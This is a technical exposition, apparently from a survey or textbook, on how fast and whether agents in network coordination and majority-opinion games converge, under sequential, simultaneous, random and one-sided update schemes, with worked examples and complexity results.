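An adversary decides who moves next and never gives E or F a turn, so E stays at 0 and F stays at 1. With E and F fixed, A's best response is to copy B, C's is to copy D, and D's is to copy the switch. B's best response is to choose 1 when the switch shows 1 and to copy C when it shows 0.

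Suppose B and D start at 1, A and C start at 0, and the switch shows 0. The adversary can then choose these moves:

| Move | Who moves, and why | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A copies B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B copies C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A copies B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | C copies D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | B copies C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | A copies B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
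| 7 | D copies the switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | C copies D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | B copies C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | A copies B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent A has gone to 1 and back twice. If the switch now changes to 1, B and D return to 1 in two moves, and the unit can repeat the ten moves when the switch goes back to 0. So each time the switch goes to 1 and back, A does so twice.

A can itself be the switch of a second unit, whose own A is the switch of a third, and so on. The number of cycles doubles from each unit to the next. With m units, the whole sequence has 12 · 2^m − 14 moves, or 12,274 for ten units (61 agents) and about 12.6 million for twenty (121 agents).

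The example relies on very unequal weights and an adversary who chooses the order of moves. For a unit to ignore the one it controls, the controlled unit's weights must be less than an eighth of its own, so with ten units the heaviest link is over 500 million times as heavy as the lightest. It is hard to imagine 61 people whose influence on one another varies that much. The adversary must also repeatedly skip agents who want to move. If F got a turn while B and D both showed 0, it would change to 0, and the unit would stop responding to its switch. Ferraioli and colleagues leave open whether agents who move in rotation or in random order could ever need exponentially many moves.

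A separate result suggests that such examples are fragile. In *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018) add a small random amount to every payoff and prove that, with high probability, any order of improving moves then ends in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n to a power that grows slowly with n. The time is polynomial if every pair of agents is linked. In the chain, noise of one part in a thousand of the heaviest weight would outweigh the links of most units. For two options, they also derive a limit of order n^8, which is 10^16 for a hundred agents, so the result describes how the time grows but not how long a particular group will take.

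### Equal weights and clear majorities

With equal weights, the number of links limits the number of moves, and a network of n agents has fewer than n²/2 links. Frischknecht, Keller and Wattenhofer (2013) show in *Convergence in (Social) Influence Networks* that an adversary can force a number of moves proportional to n².

One construction has a group P of 100 agents, each linked to every member of two other groups, A and B, which also have 100 members each. The A agents start at 0 and would switch to 1 if given a move, and the B agents start at 1 and would switch to 0, because their other neighbours outvote P. One extra agent at 0 prevents ties in P. When an A agent switches, opinion 1 gains a majority of one among P's neighbours, and all of P switches to 1. When a B agent then switches, the majority returns to 0, and so does all of P. Alternating between A and B flips P 200 times, so P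 makes 20,000 moves in a network of 503 agents, about half the number of links.

This depends on agents who react to a majority of one, and people may want a clearer margin before they change their minds. Papp and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A General Stabilization Bound for Influence Propagation in Graphs*, study agents who switch only if at least a share (1 + λ)/2 of their neighbours disagree with them, for some λ between 0 and 1. If λ = 0.4, for example, the share is 70%. The longest possible run is then about n^(1+f(λ)) moves, where

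f(λ) = the maximum, over φ between 0 and (1 − λ)/2, of log[(1 − φ)/(λ + φ)] / log[(1 − φ)/φ].

The formula describes how disagreement passes through the network. Under the 70% rule, an agent who has just switched disagrees with at most 30% of its neighbours, so at least 40% of its links must turn to disagreement before it switches again. An agent with many neighbours therefore needs more new disagreements to switch again than an agent with few. The longest runs start with a lot of disagreement around well-connected agents and pass it down through layers of agents with fewer and fewer neighbours. Each agent uses a share φ of its links to pass disagreement on. Each step down a layer divides the number of neighbours per agent by (1 − φ)/φ and multiplies the number of switches per agent by (1 − φ)/(λ + φ). For the 70% rule, the best φ is about 0.095, so agents in each layer have about 9.5 times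 fewer neighbours than those in the layer above and switch about 1.8 times as many times.

| Share of neighbours needed to switch | Longest run grows like | For n = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| just over 50% | n² | 100 million |
| 60% | n^1.51 | 1.1 million |
| 70% | n^1.27 | 120,000 |

A clear-majority rule therefore makes the process much faster, but the process can then stop in states that aren't equilibria of the original game, as it can when agents give weight to their own current opinion. For example, under the 70% rule, an agent with 60% of its neighbours against it keeps its opinion even though it would gain by switching. The speed-up also depends on equal weights. Papp and Wattenhofer cite a proof that weighted networks can take exponentially long even when agents demand a clear majority.

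So far, the adversary has chosen both the starting opinions and the order of moves. *Stabilization Bounds for Influence Propagation from a Random Initial State* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2021) keeps the adversarial order but makes each agent's starting opinion random, with both opinions equally likely. Agents who follow a bare majority can still need about n² moves on some networks. If agents switch only when more than three quarters of their neighbours disagree with them, the process almost certainly stops within about n · log n moves. For thresholds below two thirds, some networks still take n^(1+c) moves for some positive c. The theorems don't cover thresholds from two thirds to three quarters.

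### An order that always works quickly

These long runs all occur only when agents move in an unfavorable order. Chierichetti and colleagues show that the up-then-down order from the search for equilibria reaches an equilibrium quickly from any starting state, whatever the weights. Agents first switch only to 1 until nobody at 0 wants to switch, and then only to 0 until nobody at 1 wants to switch. Each agent moves at most once in each phase, so there are at most 2n moves. The result is an equilibrium because nobody at 0 wants to switch after the first phase, and the second phase can only lower the weight on 1 around each agent. Agents at 0 therefore still don't want to switch when the second phase ends, including those who moved there during it.

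When the chain of ten units starts from the adversary's initial state, all 49 agents at 0 switch to 1 in the first phase, and the process stops at consensus on 1. From the same state, the adversary's order takes 12,274 moves to bring everyone except the ten F agents to 0. Those ten then switch to 0 when they get their turns, and the group reaches consensus on 0. The order of moves can therefore determine the outcome as well as the time it takes.

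The two-phase order needs someone to manage the turns, such as a chair who first asks who wants to change to "yes" and later who wants to change to "no". As with the upward procedure, the weights must be positive but needn't be symmetric. If neighbours want to differ, Φ still exists and the process still stops as long as the weights are symmetric. But Michel and Scott (2023), in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, construct networks of such agents that need exponentially many moves in any order.

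### More than two options

With more than two options, the potential function still works if we multiply the weight of each disagreeing link by the distance between the two agents' options. Best responses therefore lead to an equilibrium when agents move one at a time, but there may be no quick way to reach one.

Lolakapuri, Bhaskar and colleagues (2019) prove in *Computational Aspects of Equilibria in Discrete Preference Games* that finding an equilibrium can be PLS-hard. PLS is the class of problems of finding a state that no small change can improve, where each change is easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method for the hardest problems in PLS, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The result is surprising because every agent wants to be close to its neighbours.

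The proof makes agents who want to be close behave like agents who want to differ. There are twelve options, each with a letter, A or B, and one of six colours. Two options are at distance 1 if their letters differ and at distance 2 if their letters are the same. Extra neighbours with strong preferences steer each agent towards the two options of its own colour. Linked agents always have different colours, so they can never choose the same option, and an agent gets as close as it can to a neighbour, at distance 1, by taking the other letter. Finding an equilibrium then means solving a known PLS-hard problem in which every agent wants to differ from its neighbours.

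The difficulty depends on the distances between options, not just on how many there are. Lolakapuri and colleagues give a fast method for options that form a tree. Everyone starts at the root, and agents move to a branch below whenever that lowers their cost. With two options, this is the upward procedure from the state where everyone shows 0. A similar method works when each option combines positions on several separate scales, such as tax and foreign policy, and the distance between two options is the sum of their distances on each scale.

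*On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games* shows that if all options are equally far apart and all neighbours count equally, best responses made in any order stop after O(n²) moves for a fixed α, the importance of an agent's own preference. The proof uses the smallest amount by which a move can lower the potential, which is 0.2 at α = 0.6 but only 0.02 at α = 0.51. This makes the bound on the number of moves ten times larger at 0.51 than it needs to be. Best responses change only at certain values of α and are the same at 0.51 as at 0.6, so the bound for 0.6 applies to both.

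### Agents who make mistakes

People don't always choose their best response. In the logit rule, an agent picked at random chooses each opinion with a probability proportional to e^(−β · cost), where β ≥ 0 measures how reliably it picks the cheaper one. In the basic model, the agent chooses 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(W1 − W0))).

This is the formula given earlier for a magnetic spin, with β = 2/T and no external field. At β = 0 the agent chooses each opinion with probability 1/2.

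The process now never stops, because any agent may make a mistake at any time. But the share of time it spends in each state settles down to a fixed value, and with symmetric weights that value is

share of time in state x = e^(−βΦ(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−βΦ) over all states. Ferraioli and colleagues credit this result to the economist Lawrence Blume. To see why it holds, take two states that differ only in agent i's opinion. The chance of going from the first to the second, divided by the chance of going back, is e^(−β · change in i's cost). Since Φ changes by the same amount as i's cost, the formula makes the second state more or less common than the first by exactly this factor. The process therefore makes the move equally often in both directions, and the shares stay constant.

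Suppose A and B influence each other with weight 1. Then Φ is 0 if they agree and 1 if they disagree, so the shares of the four states are proportional to 1 for the two in which they agree and e^(−β) for the two in which they disagree. They therefore agree for a share 1/(1 + e^(−β)) of the time. The last column of the table gives the average number of turns the pair takes to go from agreeing on 0 to agreeing on 1, counting turns in which nothing changes.

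| β | Share of time in agreement | Turns from agreement on 0 to agreement on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 10 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 301 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 44,057 |

Both kinds of agreement are equally common in the long run, but the more reliable the agents are, the longer the pair stays in one of them. To leave it, one agent has to make a mistake that lowers its payoff by 1, which happens about once every e^β turns.

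In larger groups, several agents must make mistakes before the others follow. Suppose twenty agents are all linked with weight 1 and β = 1. Because agents move one at a time, the group must pass through a 10–10 split, where Φ = 100, to get from consensus on 0 to consensus on 1. There are 184,756 such splits, but each is e^100 times rarer than a consensus, so together they are about 10^38 times rarer. A group that starts in one consensus therefore needs on the order of 10^38 turns to reach the other.

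Ferraioli and colleagues use this to bound the mixing time, the number of turns after which the starting state hardly affects the probability of finding the group in any given state. The bounds depend on the network's cutwidth. If the agents are lined up in a row, each gap between adjacent agents is crossed by links with some total weight. The cutwidth is the largest of these totals, for the ordering that makes the largest total as small as possible. A group that moves from one consensus to the other must at some point have disagreeing links of at least this total weight. The mixing time is at most e^(β · constant · cutwidth) times a factor that is polynomial in n for fixed β and bounded weights. When β is large enough, some choice of private beliefs makes the mixing time at least exponential in β times the cutwidth.

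The cutwidth is 100 for the twenty fully linked agents, but only 2 for ten triangles linked in a row, and adding more triangles doesn't raise it. Agents in a long, thin network can therefore switch opinion one part at a time, while those in a tightly knit group have to switch nearly all at once. Mixing is also fast on any network if agents are unreliable enough. When β is at most 1/(w_max · the largest number of neighbours), the mixing time is at most of order n · log n. For the group of twenty, this requires β ≤ 1/19, at which agents choose almost at random.

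Slow mixing is compatible with the quick convergence described earlier, because best-response agents only have to reach some equilibrium, while a mixing process has to lose its dependence on the starting state. The difference matters when private beliefs favour one opinion. If each of the twenty agents has belief 0.6, consensus on 1 has Φ = 3.2 and consensus on 0 has Φ = 7.2, so at β = 1 the first is e^4, or about 55 times, as common in the long run. But a group that starts at consensus on 0 would need some 10^37 turns to leave it. Over any observable period, the starting state is therefore a better guide to the group's opinion than the long-run shares.

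## Checking convergence when all agents move at once

When agents move one at a time, an agent that switches to lower its cost succeeds, because its neighbours keep their opinions during that step. When all agents move at once, its neighbours may switch too, and its new opinion is then a best response to opinions they no longer hold.

### How simultaneous moves miss the equilibrium

The smallest case is the pair A and B, who disagree and swap opinions forever. The same thing can happen inside a larger network, such as the two triangles with w = 3 when agents 1, 2 and 3 start at opinion 1 and the rest at 0.

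| Step | Agents 1, 2, 3 | Agents 4, 5, 6 | Weight of disagreeing links (Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

Agent 3 has weight 2 supporting its opinion and weight 3 opposing it, so it switches to 0, and agent 4 switches to 1 for the same reason. They have exchanged opinions, so they still disagree, and each now also disagrees with the rest of its own triangle. Both therefore switch back at the next step. The other four agents face a tie at every second step and keep their opinions, so the network alternates between these two states forever.

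Neither state is an equilibrium. The potential Φ, which falls with every move when agents take turns, goes up and down here, so we can't use it to tell where the process ends. From the same start, agents who move one at a time stop at Φ = 2.

A committee of ten in which everyone listens equally to everyone else can also fail to converge. If it splits five to five, each member sees five colleagues on the other side and only four on their own. All ten switch at once, which leaves another five-to-five split, so the switching repeats at every step. If the committee splits six to four, the four join the six, and everyone agrees after one step.

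### The period-two theorem

There are only finitely many states, and each one determines the next, so the process must eventually repeat itself. With symmetric weights, it can do so in only two ways:

**if all agents move at once, the process ends either at rest or in a two-cycle.**

Goles and Olivos proved this in *Periodic behaviour of generalized threshold functions* (1980). Haslegrave and Cannings (2016) credit Poljak and Sůra (1983) with an independent proof in *On periodical behaviour in societies with symmetric influences*, which also covers more than two opinions.

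The usual proof replaces Φ with a quantity that compares today's opinions with yesterday's. Let c_i(a, t) be the total weight of agent i's neighbours who don't show opinion a at step t. When agent i chooses its opinion for step t, it has seen its neighbours at step t − 1, so it expects to pay c_i(x_i(t), t − 1). The energy of the process is the total cost that the agents expect:

E(t) = the sum of c_i(x_i(t), t − 1) over all agents.

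The proof has three steps.

1. E(t) compares each agent's opinion today with each neighbour's opinion yesterday. Since weights are symmetric, we can also add up the same comparisons from the neighbour's side, so E(t) is the sum of c_i(x_i(t − 1), t) over all agents. In other words, today's opinions disagree with yesterday's as much as yesterday's disagree with today's.
2. Subtracting this from E(t + 1) gives the one-step change:

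   E(t + 1) − E(t) = the sum over all agents of [c_i(x_i(t + 1), t) − c_i(x_i(t − 1), t)].

3. Each bracket compares two opinions of agent i, the next one and the previous one, against the same neighbours' opinions. The next opinion is a best response to them, so it can't cost more than the previous one. If there is no tie, it costs strictly less whenever the two differ.

So E falls at every step unless every agent's opinion at t + 1 is the same as at t − 1. E has only finitely many possible values, so it must eventually stop falling, and the process has then reached a state of rest or a two-cycle.

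Mossel and Tamuz give the same proof for equal weights, with opinions −1 and +1 and squared differences. The one-step change they print should be twice as large, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

If agents keep their opinion in a tie, E must also include the self-weight of every agent who has just switched, because this tie rule has the same effect as a tiny self-weight. Private beliefs can be included by adding each agent's belief cost for its current opinion and for its previous one. The method does not extend to ties broken by coin toss. An agent between two neighbours fixed at opposite opinions will toss a coin at every step forever, and twenty such agents will keep moving among about a million states.

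The energy also explains why agents can get stuck in a two-cycle even though each one chooses correctly given what it has seen. A and B each expect a loss of 0 at every step, but each incurs a loss of 1. In the six-agent example, the agents expect a total loss of 4 at every step, but the actual total alternates between 6 and 14.

### A run that settles

Suppose six agents stand in a row, each linked to the next with weight 1, and start with opinions 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Agents 2 to 5 have two neighbours each, so they may face ties. A self-weight of 1 makes them keep their opinions in a tie, and it adds 1 to E for each of them that has just switched.

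| Step | Opinions | Disagreements with neighbours' previous opinions | Agents 2 to 5 who switched | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | | | |
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents on the left have alternating opinions, and at each step this stretch loses the agent next to those who agree. If all six agents had alternated at the start, there would have been no agreeing agents to shorten the stretch, and the whole row would have swapped opinions forever.

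### Doubling the network

Adam and colleagues prove the theorem in a different way, by turning simultaneous moves into moves made in turn:

1. Make a left copy and a right copy of every agent. Link the left copy of i to the right copy of j whenever i and j are linked, so that there are no links within a half.
2. Give the right half the starting opinions, and let the left half respond. It now shows the original network's state at step 1. Let the right half respond to that, and it shows the state at step 2. Continue in this way.
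3. The agents within a half don't listen to one another, so it makes no difference whether they move together or one by one. The halves are therefore carrying out a one-at-a-time process, which always stops.
4. Once it has stopped, the two halves show two consecutive states of the original network, each a response to the other. If the states are the same, the original network is at rest. If they differ, it is in a two-cycle.

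For A and B, the doubled network consists of two separate links, one joining the left A to the right B and the other joining the left B to the right A. If A starts at 0 and B at 1, one link settles on 1 and the other on 0, while in the original network A and B keep swapping opinions forever.

The two proofs use the same quantity. The energy E(t) is the weight of the disagreeing links in the doubled network, which is the potential for one-at-a-time updates on that network.

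Adam and colleagues first prove the result for links of equal weight. They extend it to whole-number weights by making many copies of the network, so that a neighbour with weight 3 becomes three neighbours with weight 1. The result also covers unequal thresholds, self-weights and negative weights, as long as influence is symmetric.

Doubling also shows which networks are especially prone to two-cycles. In some networks, including trees, square grids and rings with an even number of agents, the agents fall into two groups with links only between the groups. Doubling such a network produces two separate pieces that settle independently. If both settle on the same equilibrium, the original network comes to rest; otherwise it ends in a two-cycle. Adam and colleagues conclude that a network of this kind with F equilibria has F(F − 1)/2 two-cycles if ties always go to the same opinion. The ring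 of thirty agents with thresholds 1, 1, 2 repeated has 1,024 equilibria and therefore 523,776 two-cycles.

### How long it takes

The energy E also limits how long the process takes to settle. An agent's best response disagrees with neighbors who carry at most half of its total weight. Adding up half of every agent's weight counts each link once, so E starts no higher than the total weight of the links. If all weights are 1, every step before the process settles lowers E by at least 1, so the process settles within as many steps as there are links. The same limit applies to the number of moves when agents move one at a time. Out and Zehmakan (2021), in *Majority Vote in Social Networks*, attribute a limit of this order to Poljak and Turzík in 1986. Adam and colleagues' construction adds many agents, which gives a looser limit of 14m + 6n steps for m links and n agents, but this limit holds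 for any thresholds. Both limits grow at most like n².

Adam and colleagues show that trees and even-length rings settle within n steps if agents follow fixed thresholds. On a ring, each agent has one opinion that, once adopted, it will hold again two steps later whatever the other agents do. For example, suppose an agent and its neighbour both need only one supporter to show 1. If the agent shows 1, the neighbour shows 1 at the next step, and the agent shows 1 again at the step after that. Each agent can therefore change its opinion at most once if we look only at every second step. Each set of alternate agents has n/2 members, so it settles within n/2 double steps. For trees, the proof repeatedly finds an agent that has already settled, removes it and adjusts its neighbours' thresholds.

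Adam and colleagues conjectured that n steps would be enough for every network of two groups with links only between them, and 2n for all others. Frischknecht and colleagues disproved this in 2013 by constructing networks with equal weights that take on the order of n²/(log log n)² steps, close to the upper limit. Their abstract gives a slightly weaker lower bound, with log² n in the denominator.

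The simplest version of the construction uses a long row of agents that change opinion one at a time. Each agent in the row listens to its two neighbours in the row and to one agent in a control group. When the control group shows 1, an agent in the row switches to 1 as soon as the agent before it does, since two of the three agents it listens to are then at 1. A control group showing 0 returns the row to 0 in the same way. A control group of about k agents can serve a row of k² agents because each member can have many links. With k control groups taking effect in turn, the row changes k times, which takes about k³ steps in a network of about k² agents, or about n^1.5 steps for n agents. A second copy of the network with all opinions reversed triggers each control group at the right moment.

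To get closer to n², Frischknecht and colleagues make the entire network run repeatedly, then repeat that construction. In their simulations, a network of 5,518 agents took 45,985 steps to settle, over four times the conjectured 2n.

If weights differ, the energy may fall by very small amounts, so the limit on steps grows with the number of decimal places in the weights, as it does for one-at-a-time moves. Papp and Wattenhofer (2019) report that in a weighted construction from Keller, Peleg and Wattenhofer (2014), *How Even Tiny Influence Can Have a Big Impact!*, majority agents take exponentially many steps, both when they move together and when an adversary orders their moves. In Papp and Wattenhofer's own construction, agents choose the opinion with less weight behind it, and convergence takes exponentially long in any order, including simultaneous updating.

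This second construction also applies to majority agents if they move together. Reversing everyone's opinion at every second step turns a run in which agents always choose the minority opinion into a run of the majority rule, provided there are no ties. The new run takes just as long to settle. Exponential times don't require one-sided influence, since Papp and Wattenhofer's weights are symmetric. Shirzadi and colleagues associate such times with directed networks, where influence can be one-sided.

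These slow examples all need carefully chosen starting opinions. Out and Zehmakan prove that on a ring with random starting opinions, the expected time is at most log n. On a ring of 1,000 agents, the longest alternating stretch typically has about ten agents and shrinks from both ends, so it disappears in about five steps. Their experiments on real social networks, the largest with over a million YouTube users, also support a limit that grows only like a power of log n. Runs take longest when each opinion is equally likely at the start. No one has proved such a limit for all networks, but a modeller with random starting opinions can reasonably expect a short run.

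### Checking for two-cycles

A simulation should compare each state with the one two steps earlier. If they match, the run has settled, and comparing the last two states shows whether it has reached an equilibrium or a two-cycle. The first comparison lets the program stop in a two-cycle, and the second keeps it from reporting that cycle as an equilibrium.

The share of agents who hold each opinion can stay constant even when the dynamics have not converged. In the six-agent two-cycle, the number of agents with opinion 1 is always three, although agents 3 and 4 never stop switching.

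### Removing two-cycles

One remedy is to give agents self-weight. In the six-agent example, agent 3 stays at 1 if the weight of its two neighbours plus its self-weight v is at least the weight of agent 4. This means 2 + v ≥ 3, so a self-weight of at least 1 is enough. If everyone has this self-weight, the triangle split stays as it is. But it isn't an equilibrium of the original game, because agent 3 could switch alone and reduce the total weight of the neighbours it disagrees with from 3 to 2.

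A self-weight of 1 for everyone removes every two-cycle from this network, but a larger one can bring them back. Suppose agents 1, 3 and 5 start at 1, the others start at 0, and everyone has a self-weight of 2.5. Agent 3 has a weight of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for its opinion and 1 + 3 = 4 against it, so it switches, and so does agent 4. The other four never have more than 2 against them, so they keep their opinions while agents 3 and 4 swap theirs at every step. With a self-weight of 1, agents 2 and 5 would have switched to match the rest of their triangles, and the process would soon have stopped. In general, an agent can keep switching forever only if its links to agents who disagree with it and also keep switching have a total weight greater than its self-weight. The link between agents 3 and 4 has weight 3, and each of the other agents has links totaling only 2, so a self-weight of 3 or more for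 everyone rules out all two-cycles here.

Random timing removes two-cycles without changing the equilibria. Suppose each agent reconsiders its opinion with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise keeps it. If A and B disagree, there is a 1/2 chance at each step that exactly one of them switches, which brings them into agreement, so they agree after two steps on average. If each reconsiders with probability 0.9, agreement takes about 5.6 steps on average, because they usually switch together.

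The same method works on any network with positive weights. The up-then-down order gives a sequence of at most 2n single moves from any state to an equilibrium. With random timing, there is always some chance that the agents make exactly those moves, so they eventually reach an equilibrium and stay there. Which equilibrium they reach can depend on chance. For example, from the triangle split with w = 3, agents 3 and 4 are equally likely to end up both at 0 or both at 1.

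The timing does have to be random. Frischknecht and colleagues point out that if an adversary may choose any set of agents to move at each step, convergence can take arbitrarily long. In a star whose centre disagrees with all the others, the adversary can prolong the process as long as it likes by having everyone move together, then end it by letting only the centre move.

A modeller who wants a predictable schedule can divide the agents into groups that take turns. Mortveit studies such schedules in *Limit Cycle Structure for Block-Sequential Threshold Systems*. If no group contains two linked agents, moving a group together is the same as moving its members one by one, so the process always stops. In the two triangles, the groups {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6} meet this condition, and every agent gets a turn every three steps.

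### When people really move together

Simultaneous updating suits situations where people commit to a choice before they can see others' current choices. Examples are committee members who vote by secret ballot in several rounds, firms that each year choose a technical standard for the next year's products after seeing what their partners used this year, and participants in laboratory experiments who choose in rounds.

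Friends who change their minds over weeks of conversation don't all update simultaneously, because each can see the others' latest opinions before deciding. Random timing is a better model for them, and a two-cycle in a simulation of their opinions would come from the modeller's choice of simultaneous updating.

Even when people do move together, a two-cycle lasts long only if they keep making the same mistake. The ten committee members who all switch sides would notice after a round or two that they keep missing one another, and some would stay where they were. Agents who best respond to the last state cannot learn in this way. The period-two theorem is therefore more reliable as a guide to what a simulation will do than as a prediction that people will alternate forever.

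## When influence is one-sided or negative

The convergence proofs assume that any two agents influence each other equally. But influence is often one-sided, as when a columnist sways thousands of readers without knowing who they are. It can also be negative, as when someone rejects an opinion because a rival holds it.

A negative influence weight w_ij means that agent i pays |w_ij| for agreeing with j. In the majority count, a neighbour with weight −2 who shows 1 adds 2 to W0, and one who shows 0 adds 2 to W1. The earlier results rest on different assumptions:

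| Result | Needs symmetric weights? | Needs positive weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The resting states are the equilibria | no | no |
| Consensus is an equilibrium, if there are no private beliefs | no | yes |
| There is a smallest and a largest equilibrium | no | yes |
| The two-phase order reaches an equilibrium in at most 2n moves | no | yes |
| Agents who move one at a time always stop | yes | no |
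| Agents who move together end at rest or in a two-cycle | yes | no |

An equilibrium therefore exists if the weights are symmetric, even if some are negative, or if none are negative, even if influence is one-sided. A network can lack an equilibrium only if its weights are asymmetric and some are negative.

*On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti et al., 2025) shows that the game has a potential function only if the weights are symmetric. To see why, let agents i and j start at 0 while the others stay fixed. Agent i switches to 1, then j does, then i returns to 0, then j does. The link between them raises i's cost by w_ij on each of i's moves and lowers j's cost by w_ji on each of j's moves, while the effects of other neighbours cancel. A potential function would have to match these changes, which add up to 2(w_ij − w_ji). But the network has returned to its starting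 state, so the total must be zero and the two weights must be equal.

Some unequal weights are harmless because rescaling makes them symmetric, as it did for the expert and the mediocre colleague. Irfan and Ortiz prove a similar result for networks in which each agent influences all the others equally, but some agents have more influence than others. If all the influences have the same sign, agents who change their opinions one at a time always stop eventually.

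Rescaling can make the weights symmetric if two conditions hold. Any two agents' weights for each other must have the same sign or both be zero, and the product of the weights around any loop of agents must be the same in both directions.

### Three agents in a ring

The simplest network that fails these conditions has three agents in a ring, where agent 2 copies agent 1, agent 3 copies agent 2, and agent 1 copies agent 3. Each of these links has weight 1, so the product of the weights around the ring is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other.

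If agent 1 starts at 1, the others start at 0, and all three update simultaneously, the single 1 travels around the ring: (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1), and back to (1,0,0). This cycle has period three, which the period-two theorem rules out for symmetric weights. The simulation check described earlier would miss it because it compares each state only with the one two steps before. A program for one-sided networks has to check for a match with any earlier state.

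Moving one at a time doesn't guarantee an end either. Suppose the agents take turns in the order 2, 1, 3:

| Move | Who moves | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 copies 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 copies 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 copies 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 copies 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 copies 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 copies 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every move lowers the mover's cost by 1, yet after six moves the ring is back at its starting state. Each time an agent switches to agree with the agent it copies, it starts to disagree with the agent that copies it. If influence were mutual, the mover would also count this second disagreement and would face a tie.

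The ring has two equilibria, the consensus states, and other orders reach them. If agent 1 moves first, everyone then holds opinion 0. In the two-phase order, agent 2 and then agent 3 switch to 1, so everyone agrees. If we pick the next agent at random, the ring reaches consensus after three turns on average, on opinion 1 with probability 1/3 and on opinion 0 otherwise. The two-phase order reaches an equilibrium on any network with positive weights, however one-sided the influence, so agents who move in random order eventually reach one too.

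### Predicting a one-sided network

*Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete* (Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues, 2019) studies one-way links with equal weights and simultaneous updating. If influence never runs in a loop, as when a newspaper influences its readers and they influence their friends, the network settles within as many steps as its longest chain has links. Agents who listen to nobody never change, so those who listen only to them settle after one step, and so on down the chain.

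Loops make it hard to predict whether a network will settle. Chistikov and colleagues prove that deciding whether it settles from a given start is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. When links are mutual and have equal weights, a run is short enough to simulate. With one-way links, a run can last exponentially long, and no fast method works for every network unless P = PSPACE, which most researchers doubt. Deciding whether a network has any starting state from which it never settles is also PSPACE-complete.

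The proof builds a computer out of majority agents. Because the majority rule treats 0 and 1 alike, a truth value needs a pair of agents rather than one, with (1,0) for true and (0,1) for false. Swapping the two members turns true into false. To combine two statements, an agent listens to the first members of both pairs and to an agent that stays at 0, so it shows 1 only if both statements are true. With enough of these parts, the network can run any program that uses limited memory.

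The network also contains an evenly split group whose members all listen to one another, like the committee of ten that kept switching sides. If the program stops, it leaves some pair with two equal opinions, which upsets the even split, and the whole network soon agrees. The network therefore settles if and only if the program stops, so a fast way to predict whether the network settles would also predict whether the program stops.

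Apart from its links to the evenly split group, no agent in this construction listens to more than six others, so the difficulty doesn't require very well-connected agents. The result also covers weighted majorities, since equal weights are a special case. It does not apply to agents who move one at a time, because the outcome then depends on the order of moves.

Chistikov and colleagues leave open whether it is NP-complete to decide if a one-way network has an equilibrium other than consensus. The problem is NP-complete. A mutual link is two one-way links, so the satisfactory partition problem, which is already known to be NP-complete, is a special case.

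### Very long cycles

Kumar, Khina and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Fixed Points* how long the cycles can be even when every weight is 1. They study Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory whose artificial neurons follow the weighted majority rule. With symmetric weights and simultaneous updating, such a network can store only fixed patterns or two-cycles, but they aim to store long sequences.

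The construction uses many rings like the one above, with different lengths. A ring of five agents with a single 1 returns to its start after five steps, and a ring of seven after seven, so the two together return after 35. Eight rings with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 agents have 77 agents and return to their start together after 9,699,690 steps. For n neurons, Kumar and colleagues obtain cycles whose length grows at least like e^(c·√n/log n) for some constant c, and the number of different cycles also grows faster than any power of n.

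Replacing each agent with a block of agents who all listen to everyone in the previous block protects the cycles from errors. If random errors flip each member of a block of 101 with probability 0.4, the block's majority is still correct about 98% of the time, and in that case the next step removes the errors. An earlier design by Muscinelli and colleagues visits all 2^n states in a single cycle, but it needs finely tuned weights. It also can't correct errors, because an error moves the network to another point on the same cycle.

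The long cycles are less dramatic for opinion dynamics than their length suggests. In the 77-agent example, each agent repeats its own pattern within 19 steps, and only the combined pattern takes millions of steps to repeat. The cycles also depend on agents moving simultaneously. Since all the weights are positive, every ring would eventually reach consensus if the same agents moved in random order.

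### Matching against differing

If weights can also be negative, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose A wants to match B, and B wants to differ from A, so w_AB = 1 and w_BA = −1. B wants to switch whenever their opinions match, and A wants to switch whenever they differ. Game theorists call this game *matching pennies*. From (0,0), the pair moves to (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and back to (0,0), whether the two agents take turns or move together. A strong private belief can break the cycle. If A's belief has at least as much weight as its link to B, A can keep to that belief whatever B does, and B can settle on the other opinion.

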